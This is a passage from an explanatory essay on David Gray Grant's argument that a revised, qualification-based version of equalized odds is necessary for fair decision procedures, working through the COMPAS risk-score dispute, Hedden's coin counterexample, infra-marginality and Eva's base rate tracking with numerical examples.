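# David Gray Grant's argument that equalized odds is a requirement of algorithmic fairness

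## The dispute over unequal error rates

Equalized odds is a statistical criterion for whether an algorithm that classifies people is fair to different social groups. An algorithm satisfies it by making each kind of mistake at the same rate in every group. In 2023 the philosopher David Gray Grant argued in the journal *Synthese* that a procedure for making decisions about people is fair only if it satisfies a revised version of the criterion, and that several well-known objections to the standard version do not apply to the revised one. The dispute over unequal error rates took off in 2016 over software that American courts use, and many of its examples still come from the courts.

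### The COMPAS case

People booked into jail in Broward County, Florida, usually answer a questionnaire. Software called COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) turns the answers into several scores from 1 to 10, one of which rates the person's risk of committing another crime (recidivism). According to Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the questions cover topics such as prior arrests, employment, housing, drug use and crime among friends and family; none of them asks about race. Broward County used the scores mainly to decide whether to hold defendants before trial. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported that courts elsewhere use risk scores to inform decisions about release at every stage of a case.

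In ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the news organisation's reporters explain how they checked the scores against what happened next. They obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial, and matched names and dates of birth to criminal records. A new arrest within two years counted as recidivism, though traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing did not. The reporters also had to make a yes-or-no prediction out of a ten-point scale. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. They put medium and high together as "higher risk", because the maker's own guide said that supervision agencies take more interest in both. For black and white defendants the counts were these:

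| | Low risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants, no new arrest | 990 (true negatives) | 805 (false positives) |
| Black defendants, new arrest | 532 (false negatives) | 1,369 (true positives) |
| White defendants, no new arrest | 1,139 (true negatives) | 349 (false positives) |
| White defendants, new arrest | 461 (false negatives) | 505 (true positives) |

Two rates come out of such a table. The false positive rate is the share of people who lack the predicted property but whom the tool classifies as having it. The false negative rate is the share of people who have the property but whom the tool classifies as lacking it. Writing FP for the number of false positives, TN for true negatives and so on:

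False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

False negative rate = FN / (FN + TP)

Among defendants with no new arrest, 805 of 1,795 black defendants (44.9 percent) had been labeled "higher risk", compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23.5 percent). The false positive rate was therefore almost twice as high for black defendants. The false negative rate, the share of defendants with a new arrest who had been labeled low risk, was 28.0 percent for black defendants and 47.7 percent for white defendants. The disparity in false positives did not depend on merging the medium and high bands. When the reporters counted only scores of 8 and above as positive, the false positive rates fell to 16 percent for black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants, a larger ratio than before.

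The denominator matters a good deal here, and reference works sometimes get it wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate as a share of everyone predicted to have the property. On ProPublica's counts, that would give 805 out of 2,174 (37 percent) for black defendants and 349 out of 854 (41 percent) for white defendants, so the gap nearly closes and changes direction. This second calculation measures how often a "higher risk" label is mistaken, which is close to the question COMPAS's defenders preferred to debate.

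Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that its predictions were equally accurate for black and white defendants. In a separate rejoinder, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp argued that black and white defendants with the same score had about the same chance of rearrest. Later writers remember this point best, and many of them credit it to Northpointe. ProPublica's own table roughly supports it, since 63 percent of the black defendants labelled higher risk were rearrested, compared with 59 percent of the white defendants given that label.

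ProPublica's data contained a mistake, but both sides still had their facts more or less right. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) showed that the way the reporters built their two-year dataset left it with too many recidivists, giving a recidivism rate of 45.1 percent instead of 36.2 percent. This distorts the 63 and 59 percent just given. It hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people without a new arrest or only among people with one, and so does not depend on the relative sizes of the two groups.

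### Two criteria

In the same year Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, gave the name "equalized odds" to a general criterion that covers both of the rates ProPublica had compared. Let Y be the true outcome (1 for a new arrest, 0 for none), Ŷ the algorithm's prediction, and A the group a person belongs to. A predictor satisfies equalized odds if Ŷ is independent of A conditional on Y. With two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, this amounts to

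Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

Equalized odds requires groups to have equal false positive rates (the case y = 0) and equal true positive rates (y = 1). Their false negative rates are then equal too, since true positive and false negative rates add up to one. This means that once we know what a person went on to do, learning their group should not help us predict how the algorithm classified them.

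Equalized odds allows the algorithm to flag a different share of each group. An older criterion, demographic parity, requires the shares to be equal. Hardt and colleagues reject it partly because even a flawless predictor would fail it wherever the groups differ in their base rates, meaning the share of each group that has the predicted property. In ProPublica's table the base rate is 51 percent for black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, though both figures are presumably too high because of the mistake in the data. A flawless predictor always satisfies equalized odds, because it makes no errors.

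Hedden states the criteria in terms of *expected* percentages, a refinement that most philosophers in the debate accept. An algorithm that favours neither group may still produce unequal counts in a particular sample by chance, and such differences are not a sign of unfairness.

The defence of COMPAS appeals to a different criterion, calibration within groups. In Hedden's formulation, calibration requires that among people given the same risk score, the same share in each group has the predicted property, and that this share equals the score. If an algorithm assigns a risk of 0.7 to a hundred black defendants and a hundred white ones, about seventy in each group should reoffend. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10 and are not strictly probabilities, so the defenders could show only a weaker version, which requires each score to correspond to the same rearrest rate in each group but doesn't require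 that rate to equal the score. Calibration is attractive because if a 7 meant different things for black and white defendants, a judge who read it the same way for both would overestimate the danger from one group.

No tool can satisfy both criteria unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, so the dispute over COMPAS became a dispute about which criterion fairness requires.

### What Grant is claiming

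People who call equalized odds a measure of fairness may mean different things. They may mean that it is necessary for fairness, so that any violation proves unfairness, or that it is sufficient, so that satisfying it guarantees fairness. More modestly, they may mean that a violation is only evidence of unfairness, raising a suspicion that other facts about the case might remove. In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher points out that auditors who test a finished system tend to assume that a criterion is necessary, whereas engineers who build one into a system's training as a constraint tend to assume that it is sufficient. ProPublica's inference from unequal error rates to bias works only if equalized odds is necessary for fairness.

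Satisfying equalized odds is not enough to make a predictor fair. Hardt and colleagues themselves note that a predictor that gives everyone the same answer trivially satisfies the criterion. A court that detained every defendant would have a false positive rate of 100 percent and a false negative rate of zero in each group, but that would not make it fair.

Grant claims only that equalized odds is necessary for algorithmic fairness, which is what "requirement" means in the paper's title. A procedure might satisfy equalized odds and be unfair for some other reason. Grant's claim is still strong, because a single fair procedure with unequal error rates would refute it. Several people thought they had found one by the time Grant's paper appeared.

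Robert Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, objected that a large technical literature assumed that calibration and equal error rates both bear on fairness, and that philosophers had not examined the assumption. Long concluded that equal false positive rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair procedure. Hedden (2021) reached a similar conclusion using an imaginary case in which an algorithm predicts the tosses of labelled coins. The algorithm is perfectly fair to everyone, yet it violates nearly every proposed fairness criterion except calibration. By contrast, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argued that the ratio of false positives to false negatives is morally significant. Hellman held that calibration bears on what we ought to believe about a person, whereas questions of fairness are usually about how we act.

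On Hellman's view, however, a difference between groups in that ratio gives us reason to suspect unfairness but does not constitute it. Hedden is willing to grant much the same about the criteria that the coin case violates, and Fleisher extends this view to all the statistical criteria, including calibration. Grant is therefore defending a stronger claim for equalized odds than even some of the people who take error rates seriously. The difference may not matter much at first to someone who has just discovered a gap like the one in Broward County, since the gap calls for an investigation on either view. But it affects what the investigators can conclude. If equal error rates are only evidence of fairness, they may conclude that the gap was real and the procedure was still fair. If Grant is right, they cannot conclude this once they have established that the error rates differ in the sense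 of "error" that matters.

Grant is an assistant professor of philosophy who specialises in the ethics of technology, according to the University of Florida's page *David Grant, Ph.D*. He had been involved in the dispute for some time, having commented on Long's paper at a Northeastern University roundtable in April 2019. In his *Synthese* paper, he responds to the critics, chiefly Hedden, but addresses a slightly different question. Hedden mainly asks whether an algorithm's *predictions* are fair, regardless of how they are used, whereas Grant asks about one kind of fairness in making decisions.

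### Fair procedures that make mistakes

That kind is procedural fairness, which concerns how an institution reaches a decision, as distinct from whether the resulting distribution is just. Discussions of the subject usually start from a distinction that the political philosopher John Rawls (1999) draws in *A Theory of Justice*, using the example of a cake. Several people want to divide the cake, and the fair division is an equal one. If one of them cuts it and takes the last piece, that person will cut equal slices in order to get as much cake as possible. Rawls calls this perfect procedural justice because there is a standard for the right outcome that does not depend on the procedure, and a procedure that is sure to meet it.

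A criminal trial also has an independent standard for the right outcome, which is that the court convicts the defendant if they committed the offence and otherwise acquits them. But no set of rules will produce that outcome every time. A court can convict an innocent person even when it follows the law exactly and nobody has done anything wrong. Rawls calls this imperfect procedural justice. He contrasts both cases with gambling, where no independent standard exists and any distribution of winnings is fair as long as the bets were fair.

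Decisions based on predictions resemble criminal trials. Some of the people they concern, whom philosophers call decision subjects, ought to receive a certain treatment and others ought not, and no feasible procedure will sort them without error. For trials, Rawls advises choosing the rules that best serve the discovery of the truth, consistent with the other ends of the law. He does not ask in this discussion how the remaining errors should be distributed. Suppose innocent defendants from one group are twice as likely to be convicted as innocent defendants from another. Defenders of equalized odds think the procedure is unfair to the innocent defendants who face the higher risk, even if it is the most accurate one available.

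The comparison with trials does not by itself settle the matter in their favour. In *Fair equality of chances*, Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose a general principle for imperfect procedures: people who are equal in whatever justifies an advantage should have the same expectation of getting it, regardless of their group. If the true outcome is what justifies the advantage, and the decision is the advantage, the principle yields equalized odds under certain conditions. If the roles are swapped, so that people who receive the same decision must have the same expected outcome, it yields equal predictive value, which is closely related to the calibration that COMPAS's defenders invoked. Defending equalized odds on this basis therefore requires an argument for the first version over the second.

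COMPAS also differs from a trial, where the defendant's guilt is a settled fact before the jury sits, even if nobody in the courtroom knows it, because whether the police will arrest someone during the next two years is not settled when a judge decides about bail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes algorithms that report a present fact, such as whether the person holding a phone is its owner, from algorithms that predict an event. It is harder to say that a predictive algorithm got an individual right or wrong, since a score that gives someone a 70 percent risk may be accurate even if that person never offends again. The arrest record is also a doubtful standard of correctness because it counts a defendant who reoffends and escapes arrest as a non-recidivist, and a defendant whom the judge detains has less opportunity to be arrested again. Yet ProPublica's error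 rates treat the later record as the right answer, as does the standard version of equalized odds when applied to COMPAS.

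## How Grant redefines an error

Treating what happened later as the right answer causes problems even when the records are complete. Two objections to equalized odds illustrate this with algorithms that estimate everyone's risk exactly but still make more mistakes about one group than another.

### Coins in two rooms

In the imaginary case in Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, each person is randomly given a coin. The coins are biased to different degrees, and each is labeled with its objective chance of landing heads, which is a probability that doesn't depend on anyone's evidence or beliefs. Each person is then separately assigned at random to room A or room B. An algorithm uses the number on each person's coin as their risk score, and predicts that the coin will land heads if the number is above 0.5. No other method could be expected to do better, and the room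 plays no part in the prediction.

Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 people with coins labelled 0.125. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as labelled. Then 9 of the 12 coins land heads, and so does 1 of the 8. The algorithm predicted heads for the 12 people and tails for the 8, so it was wrong about 3 of the 10 people whose coins landed tails and 1 of the 10 whose coins landed heads. Its false positive rate is therefore 3/10 and its false negative rate is 1/10. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. Here the algorithm is wrong about 4 of the 10 people whose coins landed tails and 4 of the 10 whose coins landed heads, so both rates are 4/10.

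This violates both conditions of equalized odds, yet nobody in room B seems to have a complaint. Their coins are just harder to predict. Half the people in each room are heads people, so unequal base rates can't explain the violation. Hedden admits that rooms are very unlike races, since no society has oppressed people for being in room B and being there doesn't affect how a coin lands. But a counterexample to a necessary condition doesn't have to be realistic.

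In *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness*, Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2024) replace the coin in the story with each person's objective chance of committing a crime. They agree with Hedden's verdict, on the grounds that each person would have had the same score and received the same decision in the other room.

### Infra-marginality

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, raise a related objection that is closer to practice. They defend the familiar policy of estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible, choosing an acceptable level, and treating everyone above that level alike. If risk is distributed differently in two groups, this policy will generally produce different error rates even when every estimate is right. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. A single threshold treats marginal cases, the people whose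 risk is right at the threshold, the same way in every group, but error rates also depend on the risks of everyone else in the group.

Suppose a court knows each defendant's exact risk of reoffending and detains everyone whose risk is above 0.5. In one group of 100 defendants, 60 have a risk of 0.6 and 40 have a risk of 0.2. The court detains the 60, of whom we should expect 24 not to reoffend if released, and releases the 40, of whom we should expect 32 not to reoffend. The false positive rate is 24/(24 + 32), or 43 percent. In another group of 100, 30 have a risk of 0.6 and 70 have a risk of 0.2. We should expect the court to detain 12 people who would not have reoffended and release 56 who will not, so the false positive rate is 12/(12 + 56), or 18 percent.

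The false negative rates differ in the other direction, at 8/44 (18 percent) for the first group and 14/32 (44 percent) for the second. ProPublica found the same pattern in Broward County. The example shows that such a gap can appear even when nobody's risk is misjudged, but it does not show that COMPAS judged everyone's risk correctly.

Closing the gap may also require the court to do things that look worse. It could raise the second group's false positive rate to 43 percent by detaining about 21 of the 70 people whose risk is only 0.2, or lower the first group's rate to 18 percent by releasing about 35 of the 60 people whose risk is 0.6 while still detaining the other 25. Corbett-Davies and Goel object that such adjustments often mean misclassifying low-risk members of one group as high-risk, or high-risk members as low-risk, and can harm people in every group.

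The problem is older than the dispute about algorithms. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, examine a popular test for bias in lending, hiring and policing, which compares how well the decisions turn out for each group. Two groups' loan repayment rates can differ even if a bank holds everyone to one standard, because each rate is an average over people at different levels of risk, as *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) points out. So if minority borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, that may not mean the bank lends only to exceptionally qualified minority applicants. Simoiu and her co-authors analyzed 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina with a test that estimates the thresholds and the distributions of risk together, and found that the simpler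 comparison can mislead in practice too.

### Qualified or unqualified

Both objections depend on counting a classification as a mistake because of how a chance event turned out. Grant instead says a procedure makes an error about someone when it wrongly classifies them as qualified or unqualified for the treatment at the time of the decision. His version of equalized odds requires the expected error rate to be equal across groups among qualified people, and likewise among unqualified people.

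We can reconstruct this in the form that Hardt and colleagues gave to the standard criterion. Let Q be 1 if a person is qualified when the institution decides and 0 if not, let Q̂ be the procedure's classification of that person, and let A be their group. The revised criterion then requires that

Ch(Q̂ = 1 | A = 0, Q = q) = Ch(Q̂ = 1 | A = 1, Q = q), for q = 0 and for q = 1,

where Ch stands for objective chance. Two things have changed from the standard version: Q has replaced the later outcome Y, and the probabilities are now explicitly objective.

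Grant distinguishes categorical qualifications, which a person simply has or lacks, from dispositional ones, which consist in a person's objective chance of doing something. Innocence of a charge is categorical, because a defendant either committed the crime or did not. If defendants should go free before trial whenever their risk of reoffending is below a certain threshold, then being below it is a dispositional qualification for release. Grant's revised definition of an error makes little difference in categorical cases. A court that convicts an innocent person has made an error under either definition, provided the outcome we check against is the truth about the crime. But the revision matters a great deal in dispositional cases, because a person can be very likely to do something and then not do it.

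Grant quotes the autobiography of Willie Sutton, an American bank robber who wrote that he robbed banks because he loved it and that within a week or two of a robbery he would be looking for another. Sutton presumably appears in the paper as someone whose risk of reoffending was high whatever he went on to do. If a court released a man like him and he broke both legs on the way home, and so went two years without an arrest, ProPublica's method would count a "higher risk" label for him as a false positive. That seems wrong, because the label correctly described what he was like on the day of the hearing, and his accident doesn't change that.

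### Where the chance comes in

Grant holds that whether someone is qualified is not a matter of chance at the time of the decision. This is easier to accept about guilt than about reoffending, which lies in the future. But the qualification is the chance of reoffending, and a person can have that chance now, just as a coin in someone's pocket can have a 0.75 chance of landing heads.

How the procedure will classify people is still a matter of chance. Grant argues that this is true even of a deterministic algorithm, which always gives the same output for the same input. The hardware it runs on might malfunction, and chance also affects how people collect and process its inputs. For example, a clerk might mistype a defendant's date of birth. Hedden had suggested using objective chances to interpret the criteria only when the process is objectively chancy, as with the coins. In other cases,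 he would use the probabilities that a reasonable person familiar with the algorithm would assign. Grant thinks objective chances are enough in every case.

Fixing who is qualified also makes the expected error rate easy to understand. For a group's qualified members, it is the average of their individual chances of being misclassified, and the rate for unqualified members is calculated the same way. If a group has three qualified members whose chances are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, its expected rate is 0.2. A group with three qualified members who each have a 0.2 chance has the same rate. Because the criterion compares group averages, it allows some inequality between individuals within a group.

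Di Bello and colleagues start from a related principle about individuals, which they call equal protection. It requires that a protected feature such as race not give some people a higher risk of false classification than others. They argue that this principle avoids the problem raised by the coin case, because being in one room or the other doesn't affect anyone's risk of error. Grant keeps group error rates but changes the standard of correctness, whereas they keep that standard and replace group rates with individual risks. They also understand risk differently, as the probability of error given the best information reasonably available to the system's designers, so two people's risks can be equal "for all we know".

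Grant's approach assumes that there are objective chances of the right sort, and this is perhaps the assumption most open to challenge. If the present state of the world already fixes what every defendant would do if released, each defendant's chance of reoffending would seem to be either 0 or 1. Only those who would not reoffend would then fall below the threshold, so the revised criterion would be equivalent to the standard one, and the rates would again be 24/56 and 12/68. To avoid this, Grant needs events like crimes and loan defaults to have chances between 0 and 1, whatever turns out to be true in physics. He calls the nature of such chances a vexed issue and doesn't try to resolve it. But he cites accounts by Luke Glynn and by Christian List and Marcus Pivato, who argue that intermediate chances can exist in a deterministic world. He also cites Michael Strevens, who points out how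 heavily medicine relies on probabilistic generalisations and takes the probabilities in them to be objective.

### The two cases again

If we accept that the coins and defendants have these chances, the revised criterion answers both objections. Suppose the people in the rooms are competing for some benefit, and a person is qualified for it if their coin is more likely than not to land heads. In room A, the 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 are qualified and the other 8 are not. In room B, the 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 are qualified and the 10 with coins labelled 0.4 are not. The algorithm classifies everyone in both rooms correctly, however the coins land. The court in the other example also makes no errors, because it detains everyone whose risk is above the threshold and nobody whose risk is below it.

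| | Standard false positive rate | Standard false negative rate | Revised error rates (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | 3/10 | 1/10 | 0 |
| Room B | 4/10 | 4/10 | 0 |
| 60 defendants at 0.6, 40 at 0.2 | 24/56 | 8/44 | 0 |
| 30 defendants at 0.6, 70 at 0.2 | 12/68 | 14/32 | 0 |

The zeros depend on the assumption that the algorithm and the court have access to the true chances. Corbett-Davies and Goel define a person's true risk relative to the attributes that a decision maker can see, so it may differ from the person's objective chance.

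Despite these zeros, the revised criterion can still be violated. Suppose a scanner reads the labels in each room, and each misreading produces the wrong classification. If the scanners misread 1 percent of labels in room A and 5 percent in room B, those are the expected error rates, and people in room B have grounds for complaint. By Grant's standard, the court that detained low-risk people from the second group to equalise false positives also misclassified 21 of the 70 people in that group who qualified for release, and none of the 40 in the other. An adjustment meant to reduce a disparity under the standard criterion created one under the revised criterion. Grant and the critics of equalized odds therefore agree that the court should not make this adjustment.

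One might try to rebuild Hedden's case with a categorical qualification, one that people simply have or lack, so that Grant could not appeal to dispositions. Grant replies in a note that this is impossible, because the relevant chances would all be 0 or 1 and there would be no coins labelled 0.6 to put in room B. He adds that even if someone managed to construct the case, an algorithm that read the labels would still classify everyone correctly. This reply works against cases built like Hedden's, in which the algorithm has access to the fact that matters, but it does not address a trial in which the evidence points to the wrong person.

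### Are people like coins?

Other defenders of the statistical criteria have answered Hedden without changing what counts as an error. Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept that the coin algorithm is fair but deny that much follows from it about algorithms like COMPAS. We can learn a coin's bias by tossing it a thousand times, but a court cannot repeatedly release the same defendant, so it has to rely on data about similar people. Hedden's example therefore shows at most that equalized odds is unnecessary when a prediction rests only on data about the person concerned. It might still be necessary when predictions rest on data about other people, as they do in nearly all uses of machine learning.

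To show that the difference matters morally, Viganò and colleagues compare two ways of pricing a driver's car insurance. One model uses only the driver's own record. The other also uses the records of people of the same age and gender, and so may charge a careful driver for other people's accidents. Several philosophers hold that we ought to treat people as individuals, and that judging them by what similar people have done requires some justification. Viganò and colleagues suggest that part of the justification might be that the harm of misclassification is proportionate across groups, and that satisfying a criterion such as equalized odds might make it so. They do not claim to know which criterion, if any, plays that role, only that Hedden has given no reason to rule one out.

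Fleisher thinks the counterexample is easy to repair. Suppose the coins come from a factory, and all the coins in a production run have the same bias. We label each coin by looking at how other coins from its run have landed, and we use the predictions to hand out scarce goods that society has decided to allocate by lottery. The predictions now rest on data about other cases, something important is at stake, and the error rates in the two rooms are as unequal as before. Still, nobody seems to have been unfair to anyone.

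Viganò and her co-authors could answer Fleisher's example by pointing out that the data in this version come from other coins, not other people, since they say explicitly that the distinction has no moral weight for coins. But their position would then depend heavily on the contested principle about treating people as individuals. Grant doesn't need that principle, because if the factory labels are accurate, an algorithm that follows them makes no errors in his sense, wherever the data came from. His reply also covers the court with the two groups of defendants, where the predictions would in practice draw on other people's records and the answer about coins wouldn't apply.

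### Where the criterion applies

Grant is concerned with decisions, so his criterion covers procedures that allocate benefits and burdens, such as loans, jobs and pretrial detention, but not predictions on their own. This restriction excludes the original coin case, because the predictions don't affect anyone in either room. But Hedden anticipates this reply and answers that we can attach payoffs to the predictions without introducing any unfairness. He seems right, so Grant also needs his new account of errors.

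The restriction also bears on base rate tracking, a rival criterion proposed by the philosopher Benjamin Eva, on which the difference between two groups' average risk scores should equal the difference between their base rates. Fleisher reports Grant's counterexample, in which a credit-scoring algorithm overestimates the risk that black applicants will default, but only for applicants so far below the cut-off that they all get their loans anyway. Eva could reply that he is asking whether the predictions themselves are fair, not whether the procedure is. Grant thinks nothing in the situation is unfair in either sense. People who think that a false belief about someone can wrong them even if no one acts on it may disagree. Grant allows that such a belief might wrong someone, but says that whether anyone believes an algorithm's predictions is not a feature of the algorithm itself.

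Grant also assumes, for simplicity, that it is morally justifiable to detain people before trial because of their risk of reoffending. If it isn't, no level of risk qualifies anyone for detention, and every detention on that ground is an error. He sets aside what makes a particular threshold the right one, and whether the right threshold might differ from person to person, as several writers have suggested.

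The second omission matters because Grant's reply to the infra-marginality objection works only if the institution has chosen the right threshold. Suppose that the right threshold for detention is 0.7 and the court uses 0.5. All 200 defendants in the earlier example now qualify for release, but the court wrongly detains 60 of the 100 in one group and 30 of the 100 in the other. It violates the revised criterion even though it applied a single standard to everyone and knew every risk exactly. A critic can still ask whether the first group suffers a further unfairness, or whether the court has made one mistake that happens to affect more members of that group.

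## Why unequal errors are said to wrong people

A critic can ask the same question about every violation of the revised criterion. If the court mistakenly detains a defendant who qualifies for release, the defendant already has a complaint. Why should it be a further wrong that the court makes this mistake more often about people in the defendant's group?

Grant doesn't explain in his *Synthese* paper why fairness requires equalized odds. He writes that a full defence would have to investigate this question, but that it is outside the paper's scope. His positive case rests on judgments about particular examples in which unequal error rates seem unfair.

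### An argument from cases

We can reconstruct the argument like this:

1. Some procedures that misclassify people more often in one group than in another are clearly unfair.
2. The difference in error rates explains the unfairness better than rival explanations do.
3. Once we judge errors by whether people are qualified, there are no fair procedures with unequal error rates.
4. So procedural fairness requires equal error rates in this sense.

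Grant's replies to the coin case and to infra-marginality support the third premise. The other two premises depend on the examples. Hedden uses the same method to argue against equalized odds, but reaches the opposite verdicts. The method's weakness is that a judgment about a case rarely settles which feature of the case explains that judgment.

One of Grant's examples seems to involve claimants, some of them poor. In a note, Grant considers whether the poor claimants are wronged if researchers believe an algorithm's predictions about them. A plausible reconstruction has two cases. In the first, an agency uses an algorithm to decide claims for benefits, and turns down eligible poor people more often than other eligible people. In the second, the same predictions go to researchers and affect nobody's claim. The agency seems unfair to the poor claimants, but it is harder to say who treats them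 unfairly in the second case. If that is right, what matters is how often the errors deny people something they qualify for.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Grant for a similar contrast. If COMPAS produces more false positives for black inmates than for white inmates, that seems unfair to the black inmates when a positive leads to prison, but not when it leads to helpful services.

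Grant also observes that the intuitions are strongest when the group with more errors is more socially marginalized. This raises a difficulty for the second premise, because equalized odds treats the groups symmetrically. A bank that wrongly refused qualified rich applicants more often than qualified poor ones would violate it just as much as a bank that did the reverse. If the first bank seems less unfair, perhaps we are partly reacting to the second bank's errors falling on people who are already badly off. Grant could answer that both banks are unfair and that the second also makes an existing injustice worse.

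### Lending by zip code

The main rival explanation is Eva's base rate tracking, which requires the gap in average risk scores to match the gap in base rates. Eva supports it with an example, retold by Fleisher, of a bank that scores loan applicants purely by zip code. Within each zip code, black and white applicants default at similar rates, but black applicants live mostly in the poorer zip codes. A given score therefore goes with the same default rate in both groups, yet the scores seem unfair to black applicants. Corbett-Davies and Goel had earlier described a similar bank, which ignores all other relevant information about applicants in order to refuse loans to nearly all black applicants.

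Some invented numbers show how the two explanations differ. Suppose there are 100 black and 100 white applicants in two zip codes, with these chances of defaulting:

| | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer zip code, 5 percent chance | 40 | 10 |
| Poorer zip code, 15 percent chance | 40 | 10 |
| Richer zip code, 5 percent chance | 20 | 80 |

We should expect 9 of the black applicants and 6 of the white applicants to default. Suppose the bank gives everyone in the poorer zip code a score of 30 percent and everyone in the richer one a score of 5 percent, and refuses the people with the higher score. The average score is 25 percent for black applicants and 10 percent for white applicants. The averages differ by 15 points but the base rates differ by only 3, so the scores violate base rate tracking. In Eva's terms, the bank treats white applicants as much safer than black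 applicants when they are only slightly safer.

Grant attributes the unfairness to the bank's errors. If applicants qualify for a loan when their chance of defaulting is below 8 percent, 60 black applicants and 90 white applicants qualify. The bank refuses 40 of the qualified black applicants (67 percent) and 10 of the qualified white applicants (11 percent).

The explanations lead to different conclusions if the bank corrects its scores. Suppose it gives the poorer zip code a score of 10 percent, which is the true default rate there, leaves the other score at 5 percent, and lowers its cut-off so that it still refuses everyone in the poorer zip code. The two groups' average scores are now 9 and 6 percent, which match their base rates. The bank satisfies base rate tracking, but it turns away the same 40 qualified black applicants as before.

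Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) prove the general result in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*. Scores that are fully calibrated within groups always satisfy base rate tracking, because if each score equals the share of people with that score who have the property, a group's average score must equal its base rate. So Eva's original example can only work with scores that are calibrated in the weaker sense that COMPAS's defenders relied on.

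The case of the corrected bank supports Grant's explanation, since the refusals seem as objectionable as before. It doesn't refute Eva, who offers base rate tracking as a necessary condition and can say that something else is wrong with the corrected bank. Eva also concedes that the unfairness in his own example could be explained by the unjust history that produced the correlations between race, zip code and default. But he maintains that the predictions are unfair in themselves, and that we should be able to tell this from the statistics alone.

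Grant's explanation works only if some people in the poorer zip code are low-risk but their scores don't reflect it. If everyone there really had a 10 percent chance of defaulting, none of them would qualify, and the bank would make no errors in his sense. Anyone who still thought the refusals unfair would have to appeal to something like the unjust history. The example also doesn't support the revised criterion over the standard one, because the bank violates both. Of the people who would repay, it should expect to refuse 72 of 91 black applicants and 18 of 94 white applicants.

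### Does Grant's counterexample refute Eva?

Grant also argues directly against base rate tracking, using the lender that overestimates only the risk of very safe black applicants. Suppose a bank lends to anyone whose predicted default risk is below 8 percent. In each group, half the applicants have a 1 percent chance of defaulting and half have a 15 percent chance. The bank scores everyone correctly, except that it gives the safe black applicants 3 percent instead of 1. The base rate is 8 percent in both groups, but the average score is 9 percent for black applicants and 8 percent for white applicants. The scores violate base rate tracking, but every safe applicant still gets a loan.

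This would be a good counterexample if base rate tracking were a requirement on procedures for making decisions and the scores had no other use. A bank that also used the scores to set interest rates would charge the safe black applicants more, and they could reasonably object. But Eva's claim is about predictions, and the example counts against it only if we share Grant's judgment that the inflated scores aren't unfair as predictions either. Eva has no obvious reason to share that judgment. The example does show that a violation of base rate tracking need not change how an institution treats people.

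*Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* (2024) splits Eva's criterion into two halves: the gap between groups' average scores should be no larger than the gap between their base rates, and no smaller. The first half reflects the idea that different treatment needs a proportionate difference to justify it. The second implies that it is unfair to give two groups similar scores if one is much riskier, and Eva finds this at least as compelling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the intuition behind the criterion may not be universal. Airports screen everyone's bags even though passengers aren't equally likely to be carrying something forbidden, and many people regard this as a model of fairness.

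Could someone accept both explanations? Stewart and colleagues prove that an algorithm can't satisfy base rate tracking together with a version of equalized odds unless it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. Their version applies to scores. Let F⁺ be the average score among the members of a group who lack the property, and let F⁻ be the average amount by which scores fall short of 1 among those who have it. Then in any group

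average score − base rate = F⁺ − base rate × (F⁺ + F⁻).

Equalized odds makes F⁺ and F⁻ the same in both groups, and base rate tracking makes the left-hand sides the same. So the base rates are equal unless F⁺ and F⁻ are both zero, meaning the algorithm never errs.

The proof defines errors by what people go on to do, so it does not apply directly to Grant's criterion. The court that knew each defendant's exact risk had average scores of 0.44 and 0.32 for its two groups, which equalled their expected base rates. It also made no errors about who qualified for detention. It therefore satisfied both base rate tracking and revised equalized odds, even though the base rates differed and it couldn't foresee who would reoffend.

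### Evidentiary unfairness

Real courts and banks don't know anyone's exact risk, so they rely on evidence. Grant argues that this evidence tends to work against marginalized people, because marginalization produces evidence that they lack the qualifications institutions look for, even when they have them. He calls this problem evidentiary unfairness. Some widely accepted risk factors for reoffending, he says, are in effect measures of a person's "level of legitimate economic opportunity", a phrase from the COMPAS user manual. A poor defendant who is very unlikely to reoffend may share these risk factors with people who are likely to, and may have no way to show the court the difference. Grant makes the same point about employers who consider the prestige of an applicant's college and lenders who consider wealth.

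Suppose two groups each contain 100 defendants whose risk is low enough to qualify them for release. The court detains anyone who has neither a steady job nor a fixed address. In the first group, which is poor, 30 of the low-risk defendants have neither, compared with 10 in the second. The court therefore wrongly detains 30 percent of the qualified defendants in the first group and 10 percent in the second, which violates the revised criterion.

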